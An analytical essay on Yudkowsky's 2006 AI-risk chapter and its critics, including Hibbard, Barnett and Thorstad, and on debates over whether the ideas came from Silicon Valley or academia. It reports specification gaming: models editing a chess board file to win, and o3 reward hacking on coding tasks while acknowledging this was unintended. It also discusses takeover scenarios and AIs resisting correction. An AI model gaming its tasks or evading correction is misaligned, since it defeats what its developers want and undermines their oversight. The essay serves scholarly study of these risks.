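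Yudkowsky wanted AI researchers to work like civil engineers, who can't predict whether an arbitrary structure will carry 30 tons but can design a bridge that will. He thought some researchers were closer to alchemists and feared they would build an AI by piling up algorithms that happened to work. This is a fair description of how today's language models are built. Developers choose the training method, but training sets the billions of numbers that determine a model's behavior, and researchers understand only some of what those numbers do.

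His next premise is that possible minds differ far more than human minds do. Humans are alike because evolution can build complex machinery only from genes that nearly everybody has. If an organ needed ten genes, and half the population had each one independently, only one person in 1,024 would have the whole organ. Because people share this machinery, they can predict each other by imagining themselves in the other person's place. An AI needn't share any of it. Yudkowsky wrote that two AI designs might have less in common than a person and a petunia.

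People make this mistake even when they know better. In a 1996 experiment by the psychologists Justin Barrett and Frank Keil, subjects said that God could attend to many things at once, then retold stories as if God dealt with them one at a time. Another group did the same with a superintelligent computer called Uncomp, though the effect was weaker. The experiment is good evidence about human intuition, but not about which minds engineers will build. Language models learn from human writing, so they may be much less alien than a design picked at random, at least in how they talk.

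Yudkowsky treats a powerful AI as an optimization process, the idea that had replaced his earlier humanlike design. When a friend drives him to the airport through a strange city, he can't predict the turns, but he can predict that they will reach the airport. Similarly, a powerful AI's actions would be hard to predict, but it would be just as likely to achieve its goal, whatever that goal was.

He also warns against arguing from what an AI could do to what it will do. A superintelligence could make cheesecakes the size of cities, but that is no reason to expect any. He applies this "Giant Cheesecake Fallacy" to pessimists too, since an AI that could wipe out humanity might have no motive to. But he argues that an AI can harm people without being hostile. If its goal leaves people out, they are still "made out of atoms which it can use for something else". It would also have no reason to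 correct the goal, just as Yudkowsky says he wouldn't take a pill that made him enjoy murder, because he doesn't want people to die.

The argument is strongest for an AI with a goal that more matter and energy would always help it pursue. An AI with a modest goal it could finish might leave most of the world alone. Yudkowsky didn't show that powerful AIs will have the first kind of goal, though a builder who doesn't understand the system can't rule it out.

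The last premise is that programmers must get an AI's goal right before it becomes smarter than they are, because after that they can't change it without its consent. They might not get much warning. A mind a million times faster than a human brain would do a year's thinking in 31 seconds. Yudkowsky imagined such a mind ordering custom proteins from laboratories and building molecular machines about a week after it could solve the protein folding problem. Nothing like this followed when DeepMind's AlphaFold largely solved the problem of predicting protein structures in 2020, but AlphaFold is a specialised program that makes no plans, so this is weak evidence about what a fast general mind could do.

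If progress comes in sharp jumps, the first AI past the threshold may decide everyone's future. Yudkowsky concluded that one group had to get Friendly AI right on its first attempt, before anyone less careful succeeded.

### Two ways to fail

Yudkowsky divided the possible mistakes into technical failures, where the AI doesn't work the way its programmers think it does, and philosophical failures, where it does what they intended but they intended the wrong thing.

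Yudkowsky's example of a philosophical failure is an AI programmed to bring about communism. The early communists believed that their system would make people happier and give them shorter working hours. An AI could discover that this prediction was false. But if the programmers have made communism itself the goal, that discovery gives the AI no reason to abandon it. They should have given the AI the result they wanted and let it work out the means. He says the same of libertarianism or anyone else's favourite system.

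He admitted that the two are hard to tell apart. An AI that makes people smile by paralysing their faces might have misread its instructions, or its programmers might have confused smiling with happiness.

### The tanks and the weather

Yudkowsky illustrated technical failure with an old story about the US Army. Researchers had 100 photographs of camouflaged tanks among trees and 100 of trees without tanks. They trained a neural network on half of each set and tested it on the rest, and it made no mistakes. The Pentagon then found that the network did no better than chance. The tank photographs had been taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

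Holding back half the pictures was good practice, but it didn't help because all 200 had the same flaw. Many different rules can also fit the same examples. There are 2^10, or 1,024, possible black-and-white pictures with ten pixels, and 2^1,024 ways to sort them into "tank" and "no tank". After someone has labelled 100 of the pictures, 2^924 ways remain. Learning systems tend to prefer simple rules, which is a large part of why they work, but "cloudy" can be a simpler rule than "tank".

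The story is probably false, and Yudkowsky said in a footnote that he couldn't find a first-hand report. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an investigation on Gwern.net, collects versions in which the network relied on the weather, the angle of the shadows or the way a laboratory developed the film. It traces the legend to a question that the computer scientist Edward Fredkin asked at a conference in the 1960s. In an email printed in the LessWrong post *Machine learning and unintended consequences*, Fredkin says he suggested after a talk that the network had only learned to tell a sunny day from a cloudy one.

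The problem is real even if the incident never happened. In the story, though, the Army's failure did no damage, because the Pentagon could test the network in realistic conditions and send it back. People can sometimes also inspect how a network makes its decisions. The Gwern.net investigation describes a 2016 experiment in which Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a network to tell wolves from dogs by the snow in the picture. Almost all the subjects noticed the reliance on snow once software showed them what the network was using.

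Yudkowsky worried about a situation that programmers can't test in advance. A weak AI might be able to produce smiles only by pleasing people, so it would look safe. A much stronger one could manufacture anything its code counted as a smile, and by then the programmers could no longer correct it.

### The Chicago pile

Yudkowsky used the first self-sustaining nuclear reaction as an example of how slow research can lead to a sudden change. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". Nine years later, Enrico Fermi's team was stacking uranium and graphite in a squash court at the University of Chicago. Fermi calculated that *k*, the average number of new fissions each fission caused, would reach 1 between the 56th and 57th layers.

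The crew finished layer 57 on the night of 1 December 1942 and locked the control rods in place. The next day 49 people watched the 20-foot pile from a spectators' balcony, according to University of Chicago Magazine's *Manhattan's critical moment*. Fermi had the last rod pulled out in stages, and after each one the radiation rose and levelled off. At 3:25 p.m. he ordered the rod out another twelve inches, and the radiation kept rising.

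Yudkowsky asked readers to imagine an AI in which each improvement leads to *k* further improvements, and to compare 0.9994 with 1.0006. One improvement leads to a total of

1 + *k* + *k*² + *k*³ + ...

If *k* is 0.9994, this adds up to 1/(1 − 0.9994), or about 1,667, and then progress stops. If *k* is 1.0006, the number of improvements in each round keeps doubling, about every 1,156 rounds. Each doubling could take seconds or centuries, depending on how long a round lasts.

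The comparison shows that steady work can push a process past a threshold where its behaviour changes completely, and that the years physicists spent on the problem did not indicate how fast the reaction would be. It doesn't show that AI has such a threshold. Neutrons are much alike, but if Hanson was right in 1998 that the easiest improvements come first, *k* might fall as an AI gets better.

Fermi also had a good theory, and knew almost to the layer when the pile would go critical. Nobody can do a comparable calculation for AI. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, on the website of Yudkowsky's 2025 book with Nate Soares, retells the story and stresses how much Fermi's team understood beforehand. It also discusses delayed neutrons, which Yudkowsky left out in 2006. A small share of the neutrons from fission appear seconds late. Because of this delay, a pile with *k* at 1.0006 took a minute or more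 to double its output instead of roughly a second, which gave people time to react. Slow experiments and long training runs might also give people time to react to AI.

### The companion chapter

Yudkowsky's other chapter in the book is "Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks". It opens by suggesting that few people would destroy the world on purpose, so the worry is that someone will do it by mistake. The rest surveys psychological research on how people misjudge risks. In one study, people said on average that they would pay $80 to save 2,000 birds from oil ponds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. If concern barely grows when the number of victims rises a hundredfold, people may not worry much more about human extinction than about an ordinary disaster. Yudkowsky called this research "settled science", in contrast to AI. Psychologists have since had serious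 trouble replicating some of the field's famous results, though several of the classic biases have replicated well. The chapter's reasons to distrust confident opinions about AI apply to pessimists as well as optimists.

### Would a superintelligence mistake a badge for a face?

In the AI chapter, Yudkowsky used Bill Hibbard's 2001 proposal as an example of technical failure. Hibbard wanted simple machines to learn to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Programmers would then build what these machines learned into more intelligent machines as basic values. Yudkowsky asked whether such a machine would fill the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces.

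Hibbard objected that he had never proposed using a network like the Army's, and that he had already replaced fixed, built-in recognition. In his 2004 version, the machine would keep learning what happiness looks like, with people's agreement as its reward. Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, added that Yudkowsky's scenario contradicted itself because it required a machine clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley face from a human face.

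Yudkowsky agreed that a superintelligence could tell a smile from a smiley face. So could any computer, since the two images contain different pixels. He asked whether it would put them in different categories. Suppose it learned from three smiles labelled "plus" and a collection of dogs, cats, boats and cars labelled "minus", then saw its first smiley face. It couldn't tell from the picture which label the programmers would have chosen. A smarter machine would be better at applying its rule, but that rule wouldn't necessarily be the one they wanted.

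This answers the charge of contradiction. A person can know exactly what a tax law was meant to achieve and still use a loophole. But Hibbard had a better argument in his last reply. He said that people mostly agree about what counts as a human, and that a machine rewarded for agreeing with them will learn to classify things as they do. Today's image models support him, since they can easily distinguish a drawing of a smile from a smiling person.

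Yudkowsky had already suggested how the new version could fail. A powerful machine rewarded for agreement could manufacture it, for example with molecular speakers chirping "Yes! Good job!" Six years later Hibbard found a similar flaw himself. In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (Hibbard, 2012), he admitted that an AI built to his design would alter people to make them easier to satisfy. He still thought the smiley-face argument was wrong but called it moot.

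Hibbard was probably right about the smiley faces, and Yudkowsky was right that the proposal was dangerous. Their views ended up fairly close. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2014) listed MIRI as one of his affiliations and credited Yudkowsky with being at the forefront of warning about this kind of danger. He still wanted machines to learn human values statistically, but proposed that they judge outcomes at one time by the values of people at another. An AI that had to satisfy the people alive now, for example, would gain nothing by changing people later.

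The argument has resumed with more famous opponents. In 2025 David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading researchers in reinforcement learning, predicted agents that would gain superhuman abilities mainly from their own experience. *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, a reply on LessWrong, accepts the prediction but rejects their claim to know, at least in outline, how to make such agents care about human welfare.

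### Did language models refute the early writings?

Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, raised a different objection after OpenAI released the language model GPT-4. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), he pointed out that GPT-4 usually does what people mean, not just what they literally say, and gives sensible answers to moral questions. He thought MIRI should conclude that making AI safe was easier than it had expected.

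MIRI usually replies that people there doubted whether a smart AI would care about human values, not whether it would understand them. The 2006 texts support this reply. In the chapter, Yudkowsky rejects the hope that an AI will "know that's not what we meant", arguing that the AI acts on its code whether or not it knows what the programmers had in mind.

Barnett accepts this, and his claim is narrower. MIRI thought it would be hard to make an AI care about the right things, and also hard to write those things down in a form a computer could use. In a 2017 talk, for example, Soares discussed the broom in Disney's *Fantasia*, which keeps filling a cauldron until the room floods, and called it "pretty realistic" as fictional portrayals of AI go. Barnett argues that people can now ask a language model whether an outcome is good and get an answer about as reliable as an ordinary person's. They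 could use those answers as the goal, although they would still have to build a machine that pursued it.

Barnett is right that this part turned out easier. Yudkowsky had told Hibbard that getting the right classifications into an AI was a "humongous nontrivial challenge", but language models picked up many of them from ordinary text. Barnett also quotes one of Yudkowsky's colleagues admitting that the two of them hadn't expected AI to have such good language skills so early.

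But a judge that does well on ordinary cases may not be good enough as a target. A powerful optimizer would look for whatever gets the highest score, including strange outcomes that the judge scores highly only by mistake. Barnett thinks it is unreasonable to demand better-than-human judgment. That seems fair for a model that answers questions, but less so for a goal that a superintelligence would pursue as hard as it could.

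Experiments from 2025 show that models can know what people want and do something else. In *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models*, Palisade Research (2025) told models to win against a strong chess program, and some of them edited the file that recorded the position of the pieces. This was a mild version of the chess machine Hibbard had imagined, which smashed its opponent. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, reported the same year in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* that OpenAI's o3 had cheated on programming tasks. METR asked o3 ten times whether one of its tricks was what the user had intended, and it answered no each time.

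These results favour MIRI's reply, because the models didn't lack understanding. They had learned to get high scores because developers rewarded them for it. The results are much weaker evidence for catastrophe, because the same models follow most instructions as intended, and cheating on a test doesn't show that a model has a lasting goal of its own. Developers can also train against this sort of cheating if they notice it.

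### Does intelligence grow like a chain reaction?

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad disputes the chapter's premise about sudden growth. He grants that AI may reach roughly human intelligence, but doubts that it will then improve itself until it is hundreds or thousands of times more intelligent. He considers this an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence. Even if intelligence doubled every two years, a thousandfold increase would take twenty years. Fast growth also tends to end. A model from 1960 projected an infinite world population by 2026, but the actual figure is a little over eight billion.

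Thorstad's best evidence supports Hanson's old point that improvements get harder to find. Computer chips doubled in capacity about every two years between 1971 and 2014, but the research needed to sustain that pace grew eighteenfold. Thorstad also denies that better hardware makes AI proportionally more intelligent. According to *Summary*, an overview of his paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, he thinks the last fifty years of hardware gains have brought smaller and smaller gains in intelligence.

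The best reply is to concede that ideas get harder to find and estimate how fast. Over those 43 years there were about 21 doublings, so an eighteenfold rise in research means each doubling took about 14% more than the one before. Human researchers had to supply all of that research. If the chips did the research themselves, each doubling would supply up to 100% more. On those figures, growth would still speed up, and the 1996 doubling sum would be about 4.7 years instead of four.

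This calculation favors Yudkowsky. It assumes that twice the computing power does twice the research, which Thorstad disputes, and that nothing else slows the work. But it shows that diminishing returns alone don't rule out an explosion, and Thorstad doesn't claim that they do, only that supporters haven't made their case. Yudkowsky partly agreed. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) treats the returns from reinvesting intelligence in more intelligence as a set of open questions. Hanson had pressed him again on the same issue in a long exchange of blog posts, which MIRI published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). One of Hanson's posts is titled "Abstraction, Not Analogy", which is a fair criticism of an argument that relies on an analogy to a nuclear reactor.

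AI has since begun to improve AI. In 2025 Google DeepMind's coding agent AlphaEvolve, which runs on the company's Gemini models, made one of the calculations used in training Gemini 23% faster, which cut total training time by 1%. Models now write much of the code at the leading labs and do a growing share of the research. This weakens Thorstad's comparison with human-driven fields, because the supply of researchers no longer depends only on how many people a lab can hire.

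It doesn't settle the value of *k*. A lab could double its speed with AI and still have *k* below 1 if each round of improvement brought smaller gains than the last. The labs also need chips for their experiments, and a model can't produce those just by thinking. The evidence now supports Yudkowsky more than it did, but the sudden jump he thought most likely remains unproven.

People may want to prepare even if they think Thorstad is probably right, since even a modest chance of very fast change would matter a great deal. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that some precautions, such as preventing any single country or company from controlling all the data centres, will work only if governments take them beforehand.

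### What the 2025 book keeps and drops

Yudkowsky returned to the whole argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers written with Soares, MIRI's president. Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods, it will kill everyone on Earth. The title leaves out the condition about methods. Without that condition, the claim would be close to a prediction about all possible AIs, which the chapter warned against.

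The book keeps most of the chapter's account of the danger. It still argues that AI could kill people without hating them and that builders have to succeed on the first real attempt, and it again compares AI research to alchemy. The old fear was that researchers would assemble a mind they didn't understand. The book describes this as current practice, because developers grow their models rather than craft them.

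The chapter and the book also explain misplaced goals differently. In 2006 the main example was a neural network trained on a badly chosen set of pictures. The book relies more on evolution, which shaped humans to have children but produced people who invented contraception. Training could likewise give an AI desires that match its developers' aims only in familiar conditions. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has suggested that breeding animals is a better comparison, because breeders can watch the results and keep selecting for the temperament they want. Such selection works as long as the animals can't deceive or overpower the breeder.

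The biggest change is in what Yudkowsky wants people to do. In the chapter, he hoped a small group would build a Friendly AI first. He thought that stopping a technology usually required everyone's agreement, which was impossible to get, and that waiting for smarter humans would take too long. The book calls for an international ban on developing superintelligence, which governments would back with force if necessary. It also suggests making humans more intelligent so they have a better chance of solving the problem later.

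In 2006 Yudkowsky wouldn't argue for restricting supercomputers, since "yesterday's supercomputer is tomorrow's laptop". He and Soares now want international monitoring of anyone who has more than eight of the most advanced AI chips of 2024. His 2006 objection still partly applies, because chips and algorithms keep improving and a limit would have to get stricter over time. But he had expected the decisive advance to come from understanding, not computing power. The leading models depend on huge numbers of specialised chips that only a few companies can make, and which governments can count and inspect.

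## Were these texts products of Silicon Valley, of academia, or of neither?

Many of Yudkowsky's critics pay as much attention to where his ideas came from as to whether they are right. They constantly mention Silicon Valley, but hardly any of them claim that the ideas began there. Most are describing an ideology, a funder or a social circle, and where Yudkowsky lived in 1996 or 2001 can't settle such claims.

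### An ideology with British ancestors

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres use the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Cosmists expect people to merge with technology and spread through the universe. Rationalists try to reason better, effective altruists try to do as much good as they can with their time and money, and longtermists give priority to people who may live in the far future.

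Gebru and Torres's 2024 paper on this "bundle" is about the effort to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do whatever a human mind can. They argue that the values behind much of this effort are "rooted in the Anglo-American eugenics tradition of the twentieth century". On its page *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Gebru's institute, DAIR, describes the paper's question as what motivates people to build AGI. The claim is about an ideology, one with partly British origins. In an earlier Truthdig article, *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres points to Julian Huxley, an early transhumanist who was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962.

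Torres also claims that the communities behind the seven letters have always overlapped, and that Yudkowsky was Bostrom's colleague in the early Extropian movement. Silicon Valley appears in the article mainly as the place where these ideas became influential.

The dates limit how much of this can apply to the early texts. By Torres's account, Rationalism grew out of LessWrong, a website Yudkowsky founded in 2009, and longtermism emerged from effective altruism in the early 2010s. All three movements are younger than the Oxford chapter. Yudkowsky had also written the principles of Singularitarianism, so he helped create the bundle and can't simply be its product.

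Whether the eugenics charge fits depends on how eugenics is defined. Torres counts transhumanism as "liberal eugenics", and by that definition Yudkowsky's 1996 page on improving brains, "Algernon's Law", would count. But none of the three main texts ranks human groups or proposes to control who has children, and the Oxford chapter stresses how much all human minds have in common.

The label is also too broad. Truthdig defines a "TESCREAList" as anyone linked to more than one of the ideologies, which includes both Yudkowsky and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. The definition would cover Yudkowsky both in 1996, when he wanted a superintelligence as soon as possible, and today, when he wants governments to ban one. Brennan, in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, asks whether the label is informative at all. It probably indicates what these people hope technology will eventually bring, but very little about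 what they expect to happen if somebody builds a superintelligence soon.

### Becker and the press

The science journalist Adam Becker traces the ideas to similar sources. According to the publisher's summary of his book *More Everything Forever* (2025), Silicon Valley's visions of the future come from "a jumbled mix of shallow futurism and racist pseudoscience". In an interview with Hendrix (2025), *Adam Becker Takes Aim at Silicon Valley Nonsense*, Becker traced much of the thinking to eugenics and to Christian beliefs from around 1900 about the end of the world, "filtered through bad readings of science fiction".

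Yudkowsky certainly got the idea of the Singularity from a science fiction writer. The religious link is harder to establish. Members of the Extropians list noticed the idea's resemblance to theology in 1996, but to show that it came from theology, somebody would have to identify what Yudkowsky read or whom he learned it from.

Becker comes closest to naming a place. *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology* (Farrell, 2025), a review of Becker's book, reports his view that the culture behind the ideology centres on the Bay Area. This fairly describes the Rationalists in 2025, but we can't infer from it where the culture was in 1996. Farrell, a political scientist, traces the ideas to analytic philosophy and science fiction, neither of which belongs to a particular region.

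Journalists often use the label "Silicon Valley" when they are describing something else. The New York Times profile that calls Yudkowsky the Valley's doomsday preacher also says, in the DT Next reprint, that his early arguments were "hashed out among internet futurists". He had moved to Washington state by the time the profile appeared. Maréchal (2026), in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, calls talk of AGI typical Silicon Valley hype, but adds that the beliefs behind it are "no longer held merely on the fringes of the tech industry" or in obscure parts of the internet, which implies that they once were.

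*Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics* (Torres, 2025) calls Yudkowsky an "Internet philosopher", which is more accurate for the early years. It also says he predicted in 1996 that the Singularity would come in 2021. He may have done so somewhere, but the essay is poor evidence for it because that date is known only from a later copy.

Other writers focus on people and money. In *Who Is Behind the AI/Existential Risk Scare?*, published by Talking Points Memo in October 2026, Josh Marshall wrote that rationalists, effective altruists and longtermists are everywhere among both the people developing AI and the people warning about it. Karpf, in *Book Review*, credits Becker with documenting how thinkers including Yudkowsky and Bostrom support the "tech billionaire class" and are supported by it.

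### Was Silicon Valley the source or the audience?

There is evidence for a Californian origin. The Extropy Institute and Foresight were both in California, the Plan of 2000 proposed seeking donors in Silicon Valley, and Yudkowsky wrote the Oxford chapter there. Some of the writers he read early on also lived in California, though hundreds of miles from Silicon Valley. Vinge taught in San Diego, and Jerry Pournelle, whose book Yudkowsky read at nine, lived in Los Angeles.

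The first two texts were not products of Silicon Valley. Yudkowsky almost certainly wrote "Staring into the Singularity" in or near Chicago, and he wrote "Creating Friendly AI" in the Atlanta area. He had no job at a technology company, and he announced both texts to an email list with members as far away as Sweden and Australia.

The chapter's address is also less informative than it looks, because Yudkowsky developed most of the argument in Georgia, before he moved. By 2003 he already feared an accidental catastrophe, the chapter's central worry, and by 2004 he was using its smiley-face example.

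The Plan is evidence against a Silicon Valley origin more than for one. In it, Yudkowsky wanted to "encourage a community spirit in Silicon Valley that actively favors a Singularity", and considered what his institute could do if the Valley adopted "the Singularitarian ideal". He evidently didn't think it had done so yet, and he wouldn't have needed to persuade the Valley if he had got his beliefs from it.

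Yudkowsky's ideas found some support in Silicon Valley years after he wrote them down. In 2010 he introduced the founders of DeepMind, then a London start-up, to Peter Thiel, who became its first major investor, DT Next reports. Altman has said that Yudkowsky was "critical in the decision to start OpenAI". *Conversation Among Cade Metz, Michael Vassar, Jessica Taylor*, on LessWrong, suggests that Yudkowsky gained a following in Silicon Valley, when the better-known Kurzweil didn't, because his philosophy was credible to people already familiar with the language of science and technology.

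The claim about funders also depends on the text. Nobody seems to have paid for the 1996 essay, and Thiel's money came too late to support most of the thinking behind the chapter. But Brian Atkins was an internet entrepreneur, so money from the technology business supported "Creating Friendly AI".

Atkins probably influenced its argument too, since Yudkowsky started work on Friendly AI partly because Atkins wanted to stay alive. This is the clearest case of a funder affecting the early texts, and it made Yudkowsky more cautious. Yudkowsky also knew Atkins from the Extropians list, so this case supports the claim about a social circle at least as well as the one about tech money.

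### Did academia produce the arguments?

Fewer people claim that the texts were products of academia, and historians make this claim in a limited form. In *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone (2023) describe research on the danger of AI "maturing from pure speculation into a rigorous, academic discipline". They call most thought about human-level AI before about 2000 "extremely speculative". Their account of formal work begins with Yudkowsky's institute and Bostrom, who applied decision theory (the mathematics of choosing under uncertainty) and Bayesian probability (the mathematics of revising beliefs in light of evidence).

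In their history of how AI risk entered academia, Burden and colleagues say that much of the discussion in the 2000s took place in online communities as well as research centres, but they name no region. They describe two works by Yudkowsky, "Creating Friendly AI" and "Coherent Extrapolated Volition", both of which he published on the web without an academic publisher.

"Rigorous" is also a generous description of Yudkowsky's work in 2001. He never did the arithmetic that the Plan's decision rule called for, and he later conceded that "Creating Friendly AI" was incomplete. He used academic tools and learned from some academics, including Vinge, but no university had employed, taught or published him when he wrote either text.

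The Oxford chapter has a better claim to being a product of academia, because academic editors chose Yudkowsky to write it and their request for a citation changed the text. But Yudkowsky had no degree, wrote the chapter at a nonprofit in Silicon Valley, and sent the draft mostly to transhumanist lists. He had largely worked out the argument outside academia before it was edited and published there and reached new readers.

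Martin Rees, who wrote the volume's foreword, had doubts about the ideas behind the chapter. He had discussed the Singularity in an earlier book, *Our Final Century*, and Burden and colleagues quote him placing Vinge and Kurzweil "at the very edge (or even beyond) the visionary fringe". He also compared the belief in a coming Singularity to the Christian belief in the Rapture. His foreword shows that he thought global catastrophes deserved serious study, not that he accepted the idea of an intelligence explosion.

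### Could a mailing list carry California to Chicago?

Critics could object that a home address proves very little, because a teenager in Chicago who spends his evenings on a mailing list run by a Californian institute can absorb Californian ideas without ever going to California. This objection is serious, and answering it requires evidence other than dates and time zones.

Knowing where the members lived would help a little. Counting the archived messages by where their senders lived would be better than using a membership roll, because a few people tend to write most of the posts on a list. But even a mostly Californian list wouldn't show that the beliefs were local. Max More, who co-founded the Extropy Institute, had come to California from England.

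*The Extropian Principles* (More, 1998) sets out what Extropians had in common. It describes humanity as "a transitory stage in the evolutionary development of intelligence" and calls for more intelligence and an end to biological limits. Yudkowsky would have agreed with all of that in 1996. However, this is version 3.0, which is too late to have influenced his 1996 essay, so a proper comparison would need the earlier versions.

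Yudkowsky was much further from the Principles in the most original part of his essay. Max More wanted people to transform themselves, and warned against trusting an external force to solve their problems, "whether God, State, or even extraterrestrials". Yudkowsky also wanted people to work hard, but on creating minds that would answer the most important question for them. Some list members disliked the Singularity for almost exactly this reason.

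Their stated politics also match only in part. More opposed concentrated coercive power and rejected central control by "self-proclaimed experts". This is hard to reconcile with Morris's description of the TESCREAL ideologies as "crypto-authoritarian" in *What Is TESCREALism*, though people don't always act on the principles they publish. Yudkowsky shared the Extropians' distrust of government. In the Plan, he wanted his allies to fight attempts to regulate AI and evade any rules that passed. He thought certain laws might force the project to move to Australia "or, if necessary, China".

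But his stated goal in the same document was the existence of "at least one transhuman with enough power to prevent catastrophe". "Creating Friendly AI" went further and expected that the first AI to improve itself past the human level could have nearly absolute physical power over the world. That would be an extreme concentration of power. Yudkowsky later told Horgan, in *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, that he was "not an absolute libertarian", which seems true of the early texts as well.

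The best test of whether the list gave Yudkowsky a regional ideology would be whether his views moved towards those of its Californian members after he joined. There is too little evidence from before 1996 to check this properly, and the changes we can trace on the list came mostly under pressure from critics such as Hanson, who was at Berkeley, and Bostrom, a Swede.

So the list may well have strengthened his general outlook, especially his impatience with limits and regulators, though he could also have got that outlook from his family and science fiction. The evidence that the list gave him his specific arguments is much weaker, since the Californians he argued with didn't generally accept them.

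### When does origin matter?

Even if Gebru and Torres are right about eugenics, that wouldn't change how dangerous a superintelligence with the wrong goal would be. The genetic fallacy is judging a claim by its source when the reasons for it are what count. People can commit it in favor of a claim as well as against one, and the Oxford imprint doesn't make the chapter's argument sound.

Becker also makes an argument that can be judged without knowing where the ideas came from. He told Hendrix that if energy use keeps growing by 3% a year, people will be using all the energy on Earth in a couple of hundred years, and the Sun's entire output about a thousand years after that. The dates are rough, but the point is sound, because growth of 3% a year multiplies energy use about 7,000 times in three centuries. This is a good objection to the Extropian hope of "advancing without end" and to the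 infinity in the 1996 doubling calculation. It does little to weaken the Oxford chapter, whose argument requires an AI that can outwit people but not endless growth.

An argument's origin matters more when readers can't check it and have to rely on how many people believe it. Suppose ten experts reach the same conclusion independently, and each one's agreement doubles the odds that it is true. Together they multiply the odds by 2^10, or 1,024. If all ten got the idea from one person and never tested it, their agreement may only double the odds.

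Goertzel and Drexler endorsed "Creating Friendly AI", and Bostrom chose to publish the chapter. All three belonged to the same small world of futurist lists and meetings as Yudkowsky, so their support is weaker evidence than strangers' support would be. The same goes for Marshall's observation about the present. If the people who build AI and the people who warn about it come from the same groups, their agreement that superintelligence is near is also weaker evidence. They could still be right, and they can now point to working systems, which nobody could in 2001.

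Where a text came from can also suggest what its community failed to question. Farrell complains that a "monocultural community" has largely captured the debate about AI. The Extropians list doesn't quite fit that description, since its members argued fiercely about growth and about whether superintelligences would be ethical. The Singularitarian list fits it better, because Yudkowsky's rules kept members from debating at length whether a Singularity was desirable.

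Early on, few people questioned the assumption that a superintelligence would maximise expected utility, always choosing whatever gives the best average result by its own measure of value. Burden and colleagues point out that humans don't obviously behave this way, so an AI might not need to either. In their account, after the field began to expand in the mid-2010s, researchers examined its original assumptions more closely. People who come to a subject through decision theory may be slow to notice that a mind could work differently.

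Who would own AI was another neglected question. Bill Hibbard, who was in Wisconsin, pressed it in 2003, but Yudkowsky thought that owners who wanted profit would lose control of a superintelligence anyway. That may be true of a superintelligence that arrives suddenly, but it has little bearing on the years before one exists, when AI companies can already be rich and powerful. A mailing list with more political scientists and fewer programmers might have led him to spend longer on those years.
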